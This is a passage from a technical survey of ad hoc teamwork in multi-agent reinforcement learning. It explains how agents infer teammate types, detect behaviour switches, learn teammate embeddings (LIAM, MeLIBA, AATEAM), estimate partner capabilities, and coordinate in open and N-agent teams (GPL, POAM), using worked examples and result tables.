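JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is the same in both directions, and it stays finite when a prediction gives zero probability to something the teammate does.

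For a forward that passes 90% of the time and otherwise shoots, the measure works out as follows:

| Predicted probability of a pass | K |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −1 |

Below zero, the score depends only on how confident the wrong prediction is. The measure gives odd results for a teammate that acts uniformly at random, since any prediction except the uniform one then scores below zero.

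Barrett and colleagues average K over situations and teammates, which they can do because they have the teammates' programs and can find the probability of every action in every situation. An agent playing the game sees only one action at a time. A single pass could come from a forward that passes 90% of the time or from one that passes half the time, and in a large game the same situation may never recur. With people, even the action may be unclear. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues note in *RecBayes* that an agent in a human team cannot directly observe its teammates' internal states or intended actions. K is therefore much more useful to someone designing a test than to an agent during a game.

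A low score can also mean either that the library lacks the right model or that the agent doesn't know which model is right. In the full version of half field offense, every team was in the library, but the average was only about 0.30 because the agent didn't know which team it had joined. The pursuit agent whose library excluded the current team scored almost the same, 0.28. The designer could tell the two causes apart by also scoring the best single type in the library. If that type predicts well, the agent only has to identify it.

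### Teammates that switch types

An agent can also misjudge a teammate whose behaviors are all in its library if the teammate switches from one to another. The standard posterior then recovers slowly, as it did with the forward that switched from passing to shooting.

*Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) treats this as change-point detection, which means finding when a series of observations starts to follow a different pattern. In its version of the pursuit game, there are six stationary prey, and two predators must capture the same one. A predator that begins a capture has to stay with that prey for the rest of the game, so the team fails if the two choose differently. The teammate's type is the prey it is chasing. The teammate follows the shortest path only about 60% of the time, and paths to different prey often begin with the same step, so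 it is hard to infer its type from a few moves.

After each of the teammate's moves, the ad hoc agent calculates how likely each type was to make that move. It arranges the results for the last 20 moves in a grid, with one row per type and one column per move. When the teammate keeps its type, one row tends to have high values throughout. After a switch, the high values move to another row. Ravula and colleagues train a convolutional neural network, a kind often used for image recognition, to detect this shift. With six types there are 30 possible switches, so the network chooses among 31 labels, including one for no change. When it detects a switch, the agent discards its earlier evidence and starts inferring the type again.

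The length of the window makes a large difference:

| Moves in the window | Correct labels | Mean squared error in the time of the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

The network is designed to detect a switch in the middle of the window, so with a 20-move window the agent learns of the switch about ten moves late. A shorter window can halve the delay but makes the detector unreliable. With windows of 14 or 10 moves, teams took longer to capture the prey than when the agent did not try to detect switches. An existing Bayesian detector did worst. It assumes that observations between two switches follow one fixed distribution, but a predator's moves change when it turns a corner, even if it is still chasing the same prey.

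With teammates that never switched, the 20-move detector did about as well as no detector, while the two shortest windows and the Bayesian method slowed the team down. The results Ravula and colleagues describe show only that their detector does no harm when there are no switches, although they conclude that it improves performance even then. The accuracy figures also combine missed switches, false alarms and switches to the wrong type, which can harm the team to very different degrees.

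In the soccer example, if the robot detects the forward's switch after ten moves and starts again from even odds, it needs about four more moves on average to be 90% sure of the new type. That is 14 moves in total, whereas without a detector it needs 55 just to reach even odds. A false alarm also sets the robot back about four moves, so it could tolerate several false alarms for every switch it catches. In the capture game, a false alarm at the wrong moment could lead the agent to start capturing the wrong prey, and it could not correct the mistake.

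A simpler safeguard is to keep every type's probability at 1% or more. The robot would then return to even odds about nine moves after the forward's switch, without having to detect it. But it could never be more than 99% sure of either type.

*Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Non-stationary Teammates* (Santos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) also addresses changing teammates. Dodampegama and Sridharan describe its approach as learned policies combined with adversarial teammate prediction. In learning theory, an adversarial setting allows any sequence of observations, even one chosen to mislead the predictor, so the method needn't assume that the teammate keeps one type. PLASTIC's polynomial weights come from the same theory, but they are not enough here. With η = 0.5, the robot would still need about 38 moves to return to even odds. The weights' guarantee compares the agent with the best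 single type for the whole game, and no single type fits a forward that switches.

Change-point detection also doesn't handle a teammate outside the library. None of the 31 labels stands for a behavior the designer never considered, so the network outputs a wrong one. The forward that shoots only when free could look like a player that switches between "shooter" and "passer" whenever a defender arrives or leaves. The agent would keep discarding its evidence even though the forward never changed its rule.

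### Falling back on a cautious policy

When the agent has rejected every type, it can stop relying on them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention the maximin strategy, which chooses the action with the best worst case. In the joining game, an agent using maximin always stays safe, which earns 0.2, because it could lose 3 by joining. This is the right choice with the teammate that goes left 60% of the time. With a teammate that goes left 95% of the time, joining would earn 0.8 per round on average, 0.6 more than staying safe.

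Maximin gives little guidance in tasks that nobody can complete alone, because every action has the same worst case. A pursuit team, for example, needs all four predators, so if the other three refuse to help, the ad hoc agent fails whatever it does.

A single policy trained with many teammates is often a more useful fallback. In the small version of half field offense, such a policy scored almost as often as the bandit that had learned which specialized policy to use. An agent that switched to the single policy on a false alarm would therefore score only a few percentage points less often. With an unfamiliar team, the single policy may also be safer than a specialized one, but only if it trained with similar teams.

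### Mixing types

The agent can also combine its types. In the joining game, type A goes left 90% of the time and type B 20%. A mixture of 57% A and 43% B would predict the teammate's 60%. The standard posterior moves away from this mixture and toward type A as evidence accumulates.

The sum posterior, which Albrecht and colleagues designed for teammates that draw a new type every round, happens to settle at almost the right weights here. Its mixture predicts that the teammate will go left 59.8% of the time, so the agent correctly stays safe. But for a teammate that goes left 95% of the time, it predicts only 75%, so the agent would stay safe when it should join. The standard posterior would lead it to join. The designer could also have the agent estimate the mixing weight during play, as with the parameters of Albrecht and Stone's adjustable types.

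A fixed mixture works only if the teammate's behavior lies between the types in every situation. Mixing "passer" and "shooter" gives an average rate of shooting, but it doesn't capture whether the forward is more likely to shoot when free, so the agent needs a new type to model that.

### Learning a new type from a few observations

Learning a new decision tree normally takes far more data than an agent can collect in a short game. In *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates*, Barrett, Stone and colleagues introduced TwoStageTransfer, which combines a few observations of the current team with extensive records of past teams. They compare this to watching a pickup soccer game for a couple of minutes before joining in.

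In the main test, the agent had 100 steps of the current team and 50,000 steps of each of 28 others. If it simply pooled these records, the current team would make up less than 0.01% of the data. TwoStageTransfer therefore gives each past team a weight:

1. It takes one past team at a time and tries several weights for its records. It chooses the best by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.
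2. It sorts the past teams by these weights, from highest to lowest.
3. It adds their records in this order. For each team, it again looks for the best weight, this time in combination with everything it has already added.
4. It learns a decision tree from the weighted records and adds the tree to the library as a new type.

Barrett and colleagues compared TwoStageTransfer with three other algorithms that transfer knowledge from old data to a new problem, and it led to significantly more captures than any of them. Adding its tree to the 28 old trees was also significantly better than using the old trees alone. They report no such advantage for an agent that relies only on the new tree, so keeping the old trees seems worthwhile.

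They then varied how long the agent watched the current team:

| Increase in observed steps | Significant improvement? |
| --- | --- |
| 10 to 100 | No |
| 100 to 1,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | No |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that even 10 steps are enough for a useful model. Most of the model's value may instead come from the past teams' records. Testing a tree learned from those records alone would have shown how much the 10 steps contribute. The one significant improvement required 1,000 steps, twice the length of the 500-step game used to test the agent. All the teams came from the same class, so the old records were probably more helpful than they would be with a team from another source.

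In these tests, the agent watched and learned before the game began. During the game, it would first have to notice that its library was inadequate and then collect the data. If it stood still to watch, the team would catch nothing, since a capture takes all four predators. At about 13 captures per 500 steps, the team would miss nearly three captures if the agent watched for 100 steps. It would do better to keep playing with its old library or a fallback policy while recording its teammates' moves, although it would then see only how they behave when it plays that way.

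Ribeiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *TEAMSTER*, describe an agent that continues to learn, using one model of the game and another of its teammates. When it meets a new team, it can keep the game model and adapt only the teammate model. They report that it was more robust and efficient than PLASTIC-Policy in tests across four domains. Keeping the game model reduces relearning, but the agent must still learn about the team early enough in the game to benefit.

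## Replacing named types with learned descriptions of teammates

A designer who builds a library of types has to decide where one type ends and the next begins. A neural network, called the encoder, can instead turn the history of play into a short list of numbers called a teammate embedding. Instead of a 78% probability of "passer", the soccer robot might store the vector (0.4, −1.2, 0.7), which its policy takes as an extra input alongside what the robot currently sees. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, because training adjusts the encoder until its output helps predict the teammate's behavior. Teammates that behave alike tend to get similar vectors, so the policy can respond to a forward halfway between "passer" and "shooter" with something between its responses to those two types.

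Mirsky and colleagues describe embeddings as a more recent way to represent types than hand-coded programs and learned decision trees. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 show how this change happened. Their results are now dated, but two of the methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, are still the teammate-modeling algorithms in *JaxAHT*.

### One network per named type

Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues (2020) kept the named types in *AATEAM* but changed how the agent recognizes them. They thought PLASTIC-Policy took too long to switch policies when a new team stopped resembling the past team it had ranked first. Like PLASTIC-Policy, their agent learns a policy for each past team. It then plays with each team, records the game states and its own actions, and trains a separate network on each team's records.

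Each network reads the states in order. An attention mechanism weights every earlier state by its relevance to the current decision, and from the weighted states the network computes a probability for each action the agent could take. The network also keeps two internal summaries: h, which comes from the states so far, and d, which reflects the agent's earlier actions as well. Training minimizes

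loss = −log P(recorded action) + β ‖d − h‖²

where β sets the importance of the second term. The first term teaches the network to imitate the policy for its team. The second turns d into a prediction of h, so a large gap between them during play suggests that the current team is not responding as the network's own team would. At every step, the agent gives network j the weight

v_j = exp(−10 × gap_j) / Σ exp(−10 × gap_k)

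where the sum runs over all networks k. It averages the networks' action probabilities with these weights and takes the action with the highest average.

If two networks have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Gaps of 1.1 and 1.2 give the same weights, although both networks now fit the team far worse. As in a Bayesian posterior, the rescaled weights don't show that every fit is bad, but a designer could have the agent monitor the gaps directly.

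Chen and colleagues report that AATEAM significantly outperformed PLASTIC-Policy in most of their half field offense tests, with known and unknown teammates. But its weighted vote over actions doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, and neither does PLASTIC-Policy's rule of following the most probable team.

### Reconstructing what a teammate sees and does

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the type labels. Their method, LIAM, also handles teammates that are often out of sight. In their version of level-based foraging, the agent sees only four cells in each direction on a 20 × 20 grid.

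LIAM's encoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At step t it computes

z_t = encoder(own observations up to t, own actions up to t − 1)

A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct from z_t what the teammate observed and did at that moment. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average over the game of

(reconstructed observation − teammate's observation)² − log P(teammate's action | z_t)

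The teammate's observations and actions are needed only during training, as the correct answers for the decoder's predictions. After training, the designer discards the decoder, and the agent computes its embedding using only its own observations and actions.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy at the same time, but the reward does not train the encoder. The embedding therefore keeps whatever helps reconstruct the teammate, including differences that don't require the agent to change its response.

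One test game shows how the agent uses the embedding. Two agents must each reach the landmark of their own color, but each can see only the other's color, so they have to exchange messages, and different teammates use different codes. In one game, the ad hoc agent was red, and its reconstruction at first gave all three colors about equal weight. By step 7 it wrongly favored blue, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. The agent then sent more messages, watched how its teammate reacted, and turned toward the red landmark. Over many games, the reconstruction was right more than 90% of the time after ten steps, both for the agent's own color and for the teammate's action.

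Papoudakis and colleagues made ten fixed policies for the other players in each of three games, one of which was competitive. In all three, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could read the other players' observations and actions during play than to those of an agent with a memory but no teammate model. They also compared names with embeddings by training a classifier to identify which of the ten policies it faced. The classifier nearly matched LIAM in the color game, where the codes differed clearly. It did worse in the other two games because it could not tell the policies apart.

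LIAM's lead in the color game grew when the researchers combined ten ways of signaling with ten ways of moving to make 100 teammate policies. Embeddings from games with the same policy appeared in several clusters rather than one. Presumably a vector can encode the current message without identifying which of the 100 policies sent it, while a classifier has to identify the full combination of signaling and movement.

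The method needs teammates whose actions affect what the agent observes. Otherwise, as Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge, the encoder learns only an average over the possible teammates.

### A learned belief about the teammate

A single vector does not represent uncertainty about the partner, so *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains an encoder to output a mean and a variance for each number in the embedding. These describe a normal distribution, which replaces the posterior. The policy receives both the means and the variances, so it can learn to act differently while uncertainty is high, for instance by taking an action that reveals more about its partner. HBA gets the same behavior by planning, whereas this method, called MeLIBA, has to learn it from many games with partners drawn afresh from a fixed distribution.

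The embedding has two parts for each teammate. The permanent part, m, stays the same throughout the game, and the temporary part, m_t, covers whatever depends on the game so far, such as how often the agent has cooperated. For every step t, training maximizes

E[log P(teammates' future actions | m, m_t)] − KL(belief at t ‖ belief at t − 1)

The first term favors accurate predictions of the rest of the game, which researchers can check only in training, when they have the complete record. The second penalizes large changes in the belief, so the belief changes only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. As with LIAM, reward trains the policy but not the encoder.

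Zintgraf and colleagues first used the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 8, and the one who swerves earns 0. Both earn 1 if both swerve and lose 1 if they crash. The other driver was one of three programs, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. Each part of the embedding was a single number. The permanent number separated the three programs within one or two rounds, and the temporary number counted swerves. The agent used both numbers to go straight just when the other driver was about to swerve. Without the temporary part, the agent could not solve the game.

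In the cooperative game Treasure Hunt, two players carry colored coins to matching banks. Two of the three possible partners collect only one color and the third alternates, so the agent should collect the colors its partner leaves. MeLIBA scored 10.1, compared with 7.7 for an agent with a memory but no teammate model and 1.3 for a policy that could not adapt. An earlier method, which gives the policy one random draw from the belief instead of the mean and variance that MeLIBA uses, scored 10.2. Predicting the partner's actions clearly helped in this game, but including the belief's uncertainty in the policy's input made no measurable difference.

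| | AATEAM | LIAM | MeLIBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input during play | States of the game, own last action | Own observations and actions | States, everyone's actions, own rewards |
| Available only in training | Team labels, recorded actions to imitate | Teammates' observations and actions | Teammates' future actions |
| What decides the action | Weighted vote of the networks | Policy that receives one vector | Policy that receives means and variances |

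Later work extends teammate modeling to teams that vary in size. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes POAM, in which each controlled agent learns its own policy while modeling all the other members. Mirsky and colleagues consider a separate method, graph-based policy learning, suitable when the number of teammates changes.

### The training population as a library

LIAM and MeLIBA have no list of types, but they learn from a list of partners. Suppose the robot trains with equal numbers of the passers and shooters from the introductory example. The action part of LIAM's loss is lowest when the decoder's prediction equals

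P(next action | history) = Σ P(θ | history) P(next action | θ)

where the sum runs over the training population. This is the prediction a type-based agent would make with the same two types in its library. The prior has not gone either, since it is the share of training games in which each partner appears.

The ideal prediction for a pass is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × P(passer), which lies between 0.2 and 0.7. If the robot meets a forward that passes 95% of the time, nothing in training would lead even a perfectly trained network to predict more than 70%. The network may also behave unpredictably, because histories like this forward's are rare in training. This forward passes 20 times in a row in more than a third of 20-move stretches, whereas a training passer does so in about one in 1,250. The loss therefore barely constrains which vector the encoder produces for such a history, and the policy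 has had little training on that vector.

A more ordinary history can be worse because nothing about it looks unusual. The forward in the earlier example shoots when free and passes when a defender closes in. Neither training type pays attention to defenders, so the encoder could minimize its loss without recording where they were. If the forward is marked half the time, 50 moves contain about 25 passes and 25 shots. Given this training population, that record implies a 99.9% probability that the forward is a "passer". The robot would get a vector like those it saw in training, and its policy would respond as if the forward were a passer, even though the forward's choices depend on the defenders.

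The original experiments could not expose this problem because Papoudakis and colleagues measured returns with the policies LIAM had trained with, and Zintgraf and colleagues drew their test partners from the training distribution. High scores in those tests show that the encoders can tell familiar partners apart. In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, which keeps training and test teammates separate, modeling teammates helped mainly in games with distinct roles.

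### Adapting from the history alone

In-context reinforcement learning has no separate teammate model at all. It trains one large sequence model to choose actions directly from a long record of past observations, actions and rewards, and any adaptation has to come from that record. Jing and colleagues tested two versions in OvercookedV2:

- Algorithm Distillation uses complete learning histories. A reinforcement learner starts with random play beside one teammate and improves over many games, while the model learns to predict its next action at every stage. The hope is that the model will reproduce the improvement with a new teammate.
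- The Decision-Pretrained Transformer sees a record of play with a teammate and learns to predict what an expert would do next. The record serves only to identify the teammate.

Both minimize −Σ log P(target action | history) but differ in whose actions they predict. Their training population had 80 teammates per kitchen layout, made with algorithms such as Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv and CoMeDi. About 150 million steps per layout remained after filtering.

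The test teammates were hand-written cooks from four families, ranging from cooks that contribute little on their own to cooks that can do nearly everything alone. Jing and colleagues added a third method, an offline version of AMAGO, which learns from the same records but maximizes return instead of imitating actions. The average returns were:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO, offline | Random player |
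| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Even these low averages overstate how much the trained agents contributed. In four of the six familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both scored 40 with the most self-sufficient cooks, but a random player scored between 35 and 40 with them, so the cooks were earning nearly all the points. With the two least cooperative families, both methods scored 0 in those kitchens. The game deducts points for wrong dishes, and in a fifth kitchen the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least cooperative family, while a random player scored 0.

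The returns also stayed flat over 100 games with the same teammate, where an adapting agent should have improved. Jing and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Extending the history from 250 to 2,000 steps brought no consistent gain, and going up to 10,000 helped only in some settings.
- Larger models did modestly better but still did not improve during play.
- Adding the teammate's actions to the input raised Algorithm Distillation's worst score from −18.0 to −2.2. In that kitchen, both methods still averaged less than a random player.

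This would be expected if an unfamiliar teammate produces a history the model cannot interpret, but the benchmark does not isolate that cause. Jing and colleagues report that the weakness persisted with held-out teammates from reinforcement learning, which should be closer to the training population than hand-written cooks are. The models may therefore have learned little about adapting to any teammate. Comparing returns in the same kitchens with training teammates, held-out teammates from the same algorithms and hand-written cooks would show how much returns fall with each step away from the training population.

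The random player is also only a lower reference point, so a score of 0 with an uncooperative cook means less if even the best partner could earn almost nothing with that cook. The benchmark is strong evidence that a long history doesn't guarantee adaptation, but it is weaker evidence about agents trained explicitly to predict their teammates, because it covers one game and did not include LIAM or MeLIBA.

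### Estimating what a partner can do

A person who leaves a plate for the robot to carry may be acting out of habit, following a plan, or unable to lift plates. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) estimate what a partner is able to do. Unlike policies, which are specific to a task, these estimates are likely to carry over to new tasks, because a person who cannot lift plates in one task probably cannot lift them in another.

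Their method, CE-CM, describes a partner with a list of ones and zeros, one for each capability. If a partner attempts something it lacks the capability for, nothing changes. The two agents share a known goal. After each task, the robot does the following:

1. It draws many candidate lists at random.
2. For each list, it computes the joint plan that a team with those capabilities would follow.
3. It keeps the list if the planned course of events is close enough to what actually happened.
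4. It adds the kept lists to those from earlier tasks and calculates how many of them contain each capability. If the share exceeds a threshold, the robot assumes that the partner has that capability.
5. It makes a joint plan for the next task and carries out only its own part.

Suppose there are two capabilities, lifting plates and entering the bedroom, and the person leaves a plate in the bedroom for the robot. Three of the four possible capability lists explain this: lifting only, bedroom access only, and neither. Each capability appears in one of the three, so with a threshold of one half the robot assumes the person can do neither. The person then carries a plate across the kitchen. Two lists explain this, and both include lifting. Over the two tasks, lifting appears in three of the five kept lists and bedroom access in two, so the robot now correctly assumes the person can lift plates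 but not enter the bedroom.

Only one list explains both tasks, yet the shares are just 0.6 and 0.4, because CE-CM adds evidence across tasks instead of multiplying it, just as the sum posterior adds it across moves. A single misleading task therefore does less harm, but the shares also converge more slowly on one list.

Tisnikar and colleagues tested CE-CM in a simulated household with 20 capabilities, or about a million possible lists. After five tasks, the estimates had almost no errors. The simulated human could override the robot when their plans conflicted, and at first this happened to about 75% of actions. That share fell below 30% with a highly capable human and below 5% with one that could handle objects only in the bathroom and kitchen. The remaining overrides were partly due to correct actions being done in a different order.

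In Overcooked, with ten capabilities, about 20% of the estimates were still wrong after five tasks. A dish can be made in many equally good ways, so a partner may leave the tomatoes alone only because its plan starts with the plates. The simulated partners also used the same kind of planner that the robot used to interpret them, which makes the household result a favorable case.

People plan less predictably. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, and many of the games differed considerably from the single plan that CE-CM expects. They therefore developed CE-CM-Div, which computes several different plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them resembles the game. This improved the estimates substantially, but the analysis was offline, so it does not show that people would have worked better with the resulting robot. Allowing more plans also makes it harder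 to tell whether someone is unable to do a task or prefers not to, because a capable person who avoids plates can now match one of the plans too.

CE-CM needs no training population. Instead of a library, it uses a list of capabilities, a planner, and the assumption that the partner shares the robot's goals. That assumption does not cover someone who can lift plates but dislikes doing so.

### Comparing types, embeddings and capabilities

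Named types are the easiest to read. A designer who sees "passer, 78%" knows what the agent expects and can judge whether that is reasonable. Embeddings need interpretation. In the Game of Chicken, two numbers were enough to show what the encoder had learned, but in Treasure Hunt, Zintgraf and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to read the partner's type from the embedding, and such a classifier can only output the labels it was trained on. Capability lists are readable and also suggest a remedy, since a designer who sees "cannot lift plates" knows which work to give the robot.

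The methods also need different kinds of data. PLASTIC's decision trees need only recordings, so a designer can model a team without playing with it. LIAM's policy has to practice with its teammates, and Papoudakis and colleagues used 10 to 40 million steps per game, along with records of what the teammates saw. That is feasible with programs in a simulator but far harder with people, whose observations are not available as a data file. An agent with a library can add a new team by storing one more tree, while an encoder and its policy need further training with old and new partners together. CE-CM avoids training but needs a working simulator and many planning runs after each task.

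A mismatch is easiest to detect with named types, because each type assigns a probability to every action. The agent can apply the statistical test of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy to one type at a time and conclude that none fits. An embedding alone does not support such a test. MeLIBA's variance reflects uncertainty among familiar partners, so it can shrink even while the agent watches a stranger, just as a posterior over named types can concentrate on the closest wrong one. The agent also cannot rely on unfamiliar teammates getting unusual vectors, because the forward that reacts to defenders may get an ordinary one.

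A designer could instead keep the decoder after training. The decoder predicts the teammate's actions, so the agent can test those predictions against what the teammate does, as it would test a type. This works only when the agent can see the teammate's actions, which LIAM's agent often cannot. If the predictions fail the test, the decoder may be unable to represent the teammate, or the encoder may have produced the wrong vector for a teammate the decoder could represent. Searching for the vector that best explains the observed actions would help to distinguish these cases.

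CE-CM also has a simple warning sign: if the robot rejects every candidate list after a task, no combination of capabilities it tried explains what the partner did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many lists the robot tried and how close a match it required.

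## Controlling several agents in a mixed team

LIAM, MeLIBA and most of the other agents described so far play in teams of fixed size, and their designer controls just one player. In practice, teammates may arrive or leave during a task, and one company may supply several of the robots on a team.

### Teammates who come and go

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a network built for two teammates cannot simply accept a third. The designer can reserve empty slots for players who might turn up, but the network gets little practice with slots that are usually empty. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe an agent that can handle any number of teammates. Their method, graph-based policy learning (GPL), repeats these steps throughout the game:

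1. A recurrent network updates one type vector for each player, based on the latest state of the game. If a teammate has left, the agent deletes its vector. If a teammate has arrived, the agent adds a new one.
2. A graph neural network treats the players as nodes that pass information to one another. From the type vectors, it computes the probability of each action for each teammate, so its prediction for one teammate can depend on who else is present.
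3. Two more networks estimate values. One estimates how much a single player's action contributes to the ad hoc agent's return, and the other how much any two players' actions contribute together.
4. The agent adds up these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities, for each of its own actions and takes the action with the highest total.

The same networks serve every player and every pair, so a new teammate only adds terms to the sum. For the ad hoc agent's action a, the sum is

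Q(a) = Q₀(a) + Σ P_j(b) [Q_j(b) + Q₀_j(a, b)] + Σ P_j(b) P_k(c) Q_jk(b, c)

where 0 stands for the ad hoc agent, the first sum runs over each teammate j and its possible actions b, and the last over each pair of teammates j and k and their possible actions b and c. Only Q₀(a) and Q₀_j(a, b) depend on a, so these terms alone decide what the agent does. The others complete the estimate of the return, which the agent needs for learning.

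Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q₀ is 0.10 for running into space and 0.20 for waiting. If the forward passes, running adds 0.30 and waiting adds nothing. If the forward shoots, running subtracts 0.10 and waiting adds 0.20. When the forward has a 70% chance of passing, running is worth 0.28 and waiting 0.26, so the robot runs. Then a winger joins who runs into the same space 60% of the time, which subtracts 0.20 from the value of running if the robot runs there too. Running is now worth 0.16, so the robot waits. When the winger leaves, its term disappears and the robot runs again.

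Estimating the value of a joint action as a sum of individual and pairwise values greatly reduces computation. Ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions, but only 50 individual values and 1,125 pairwise ones. However, such a sum cannot represent a benefit that appears only when three players act together, such as lifting a box that needs three robots.

GPL learns its type vectors without labels. It trains one copy of the recurrent network on errors in predicting teammates' actions and another on errors in predicting the return. The agent also learns from its teammates' successes. In Fort Attack, an untrained guard seldom hits an attacker, so it has little experience of how useful a hit is. When it sees another guard hit an attacker, GPL raises its estimate of the value of that guard's shot. Because all guards share the same network, the estimate for the agent's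 own shots rises too.

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in level-based foraging, Fort Attack and Wolfpack, a hunting game in which at least two players must stand next to the prey. They trained the agent with at most three players in foraging and Wolfpack and six in Fort Attack, then raised these limits to five and ten. The average returns in the larger teams were:

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Fort Attack |
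| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPL with soft policy iteration | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| GPL with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network with action predictions as extra input | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network without action predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Q-learning with empty slots | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

The graph network in the third row also predicts its teammates' actions, so GPL's lead over it probably comes from combining the predictions with individual and pairwise values. The teams were larger than in training, but their members came from the same set of types, so the test measures how well the agent copes with unfamiliar team sizes and gives little evidence of how it copes with unfamiliar behavior. Rahman and colleagues also tested a later version of GPL, which sees only part of the game, with teammates it had not met in training.

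### The N-agent problem

In GPL, the designer still controls only one agent. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse where companies A and B both have robots, and lifting a box takes three of them. Company A may supply one robot for one box and two for the next. Its engineers can prepare their own robots to work together, but those robots must also work with B's.

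The formal problem has a set C of controlled agents, whose policies the designer's algorithm produces, and a set U of uncontrolled agents, who don't work against them. Before each game, a sampling procedure X(U, C) forms a team of M players:

1. It draws the number of controlled agents, N, which is at least 1 and less than M.
2. It draws N agents from C.
3. It draws the other M − N agents from U.

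The team then stays together for the whole game, whereas GPL's teammates can change during play. The objective is

max over θ of E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

where θ stands for the parameters of the controlled policies, r_t is the team's reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation covers the teams that X may draw as well as what happens in the game. The designer can choose θ but has no say over U or X. If N is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, and if the designer controls all M players, it is ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning.

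### Why copies of one agent can fail

Installing a copy of a good ad hoc agent in every controlled robot can go wrong, as Wang and colleagues show with a three-player game. Each player simultaneously chooses 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player chooses 1. Uncontrolled players independently choose 1 with probability 1/3, which would be the best choice if all three players had to use the same probability.

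Suppose the designer controls one agent, which chooses 1 with probability q. The team wins if the agent chooses 0 and exactly one teammate chooses 1, or if the agent chooses 1 and both teammates choose 0:

P(win) = (1 − q) × 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 + q × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

Since q cancels out, every policy is a best response, and training with one controlled agent gives no reason to prefer any of them. With two copies of the agent and one uncontrolled player, the probability becomes

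P(win) = 2q(1 − q) × 2/3 + (1 − q)² × 1/3 = (1 − q)(1/3 + q)

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is again 4/9.

| Policy | Wins with one controlled agent | Wins with two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 with probability 1/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Always 1 | 4/9 | 0 |
| One agent always 0, the other always 1 | – | 2/3 |

"Always 1" is optimal for a single controlled agent, but two copies of it never win. Two agents with different roles, one choosing 0 and the other choosing 1, win whenever the uncontrolled player chooses 0. No other policy does better, because the team wins only a third of the time when both controlled agents choose 0, and never when both choose 1.

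The copies can fail here even if they know exactly how the uncontrolled player behaves, so a perfect type library would not help them. They lack an agreement with each other, which the designer could arrange in advance.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training agents for a 25-round version with 3 points per win. With two controlled agents, the best possible average is 50 points. Agents trained as part of a group averaged 48.9, while copies of an agent trained as the only controlled player averaged 22.5. The game is an extreme case because single-agent training does not favor any one policy. Copies may do better in games where one policy is clearly best for a single agent.

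### How POAM works

POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling) extends LIAM to several controlled agents. Each controlled agent has an encoder and a training loss like LIAM's. One decoder predicts the observations of every other player on the team, and another predicts their actions. Those players include the other controlled agents, whose policies keep changing as they learn. In one of the test games, the decoder predicted these agents' actions less accurately than those of uncontrolled teammates, whose policies were fixed.

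All controlled agents share one policy network, so the number of agents can vary. The network receives the observations and embedding that LIAM's policy uses, plus an identification number for each agent, which allows the agents to take different roles. Without this number, two agents with the same history would have identical action probabilities, like the copies in the three-player game.

During training, a second network called the critic predicts the return. The agent makes an action more probable if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it was worse. The critic learns from the records of all players, including the uncontrolled ones. These teammates initially play better than the controlled agents, so their records include situations that the controlled agents would rarely reach by themselves. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' records,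 because its learning rule, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is very sensitive to data that a different policy produced. Training the critic on the uncontrolled agents' records improved performance significantly in both tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

Like LIAM, POAM needs its teammates' observations during training, and company B is unlikely to share what its robots see.

### Five tasks and three baselines

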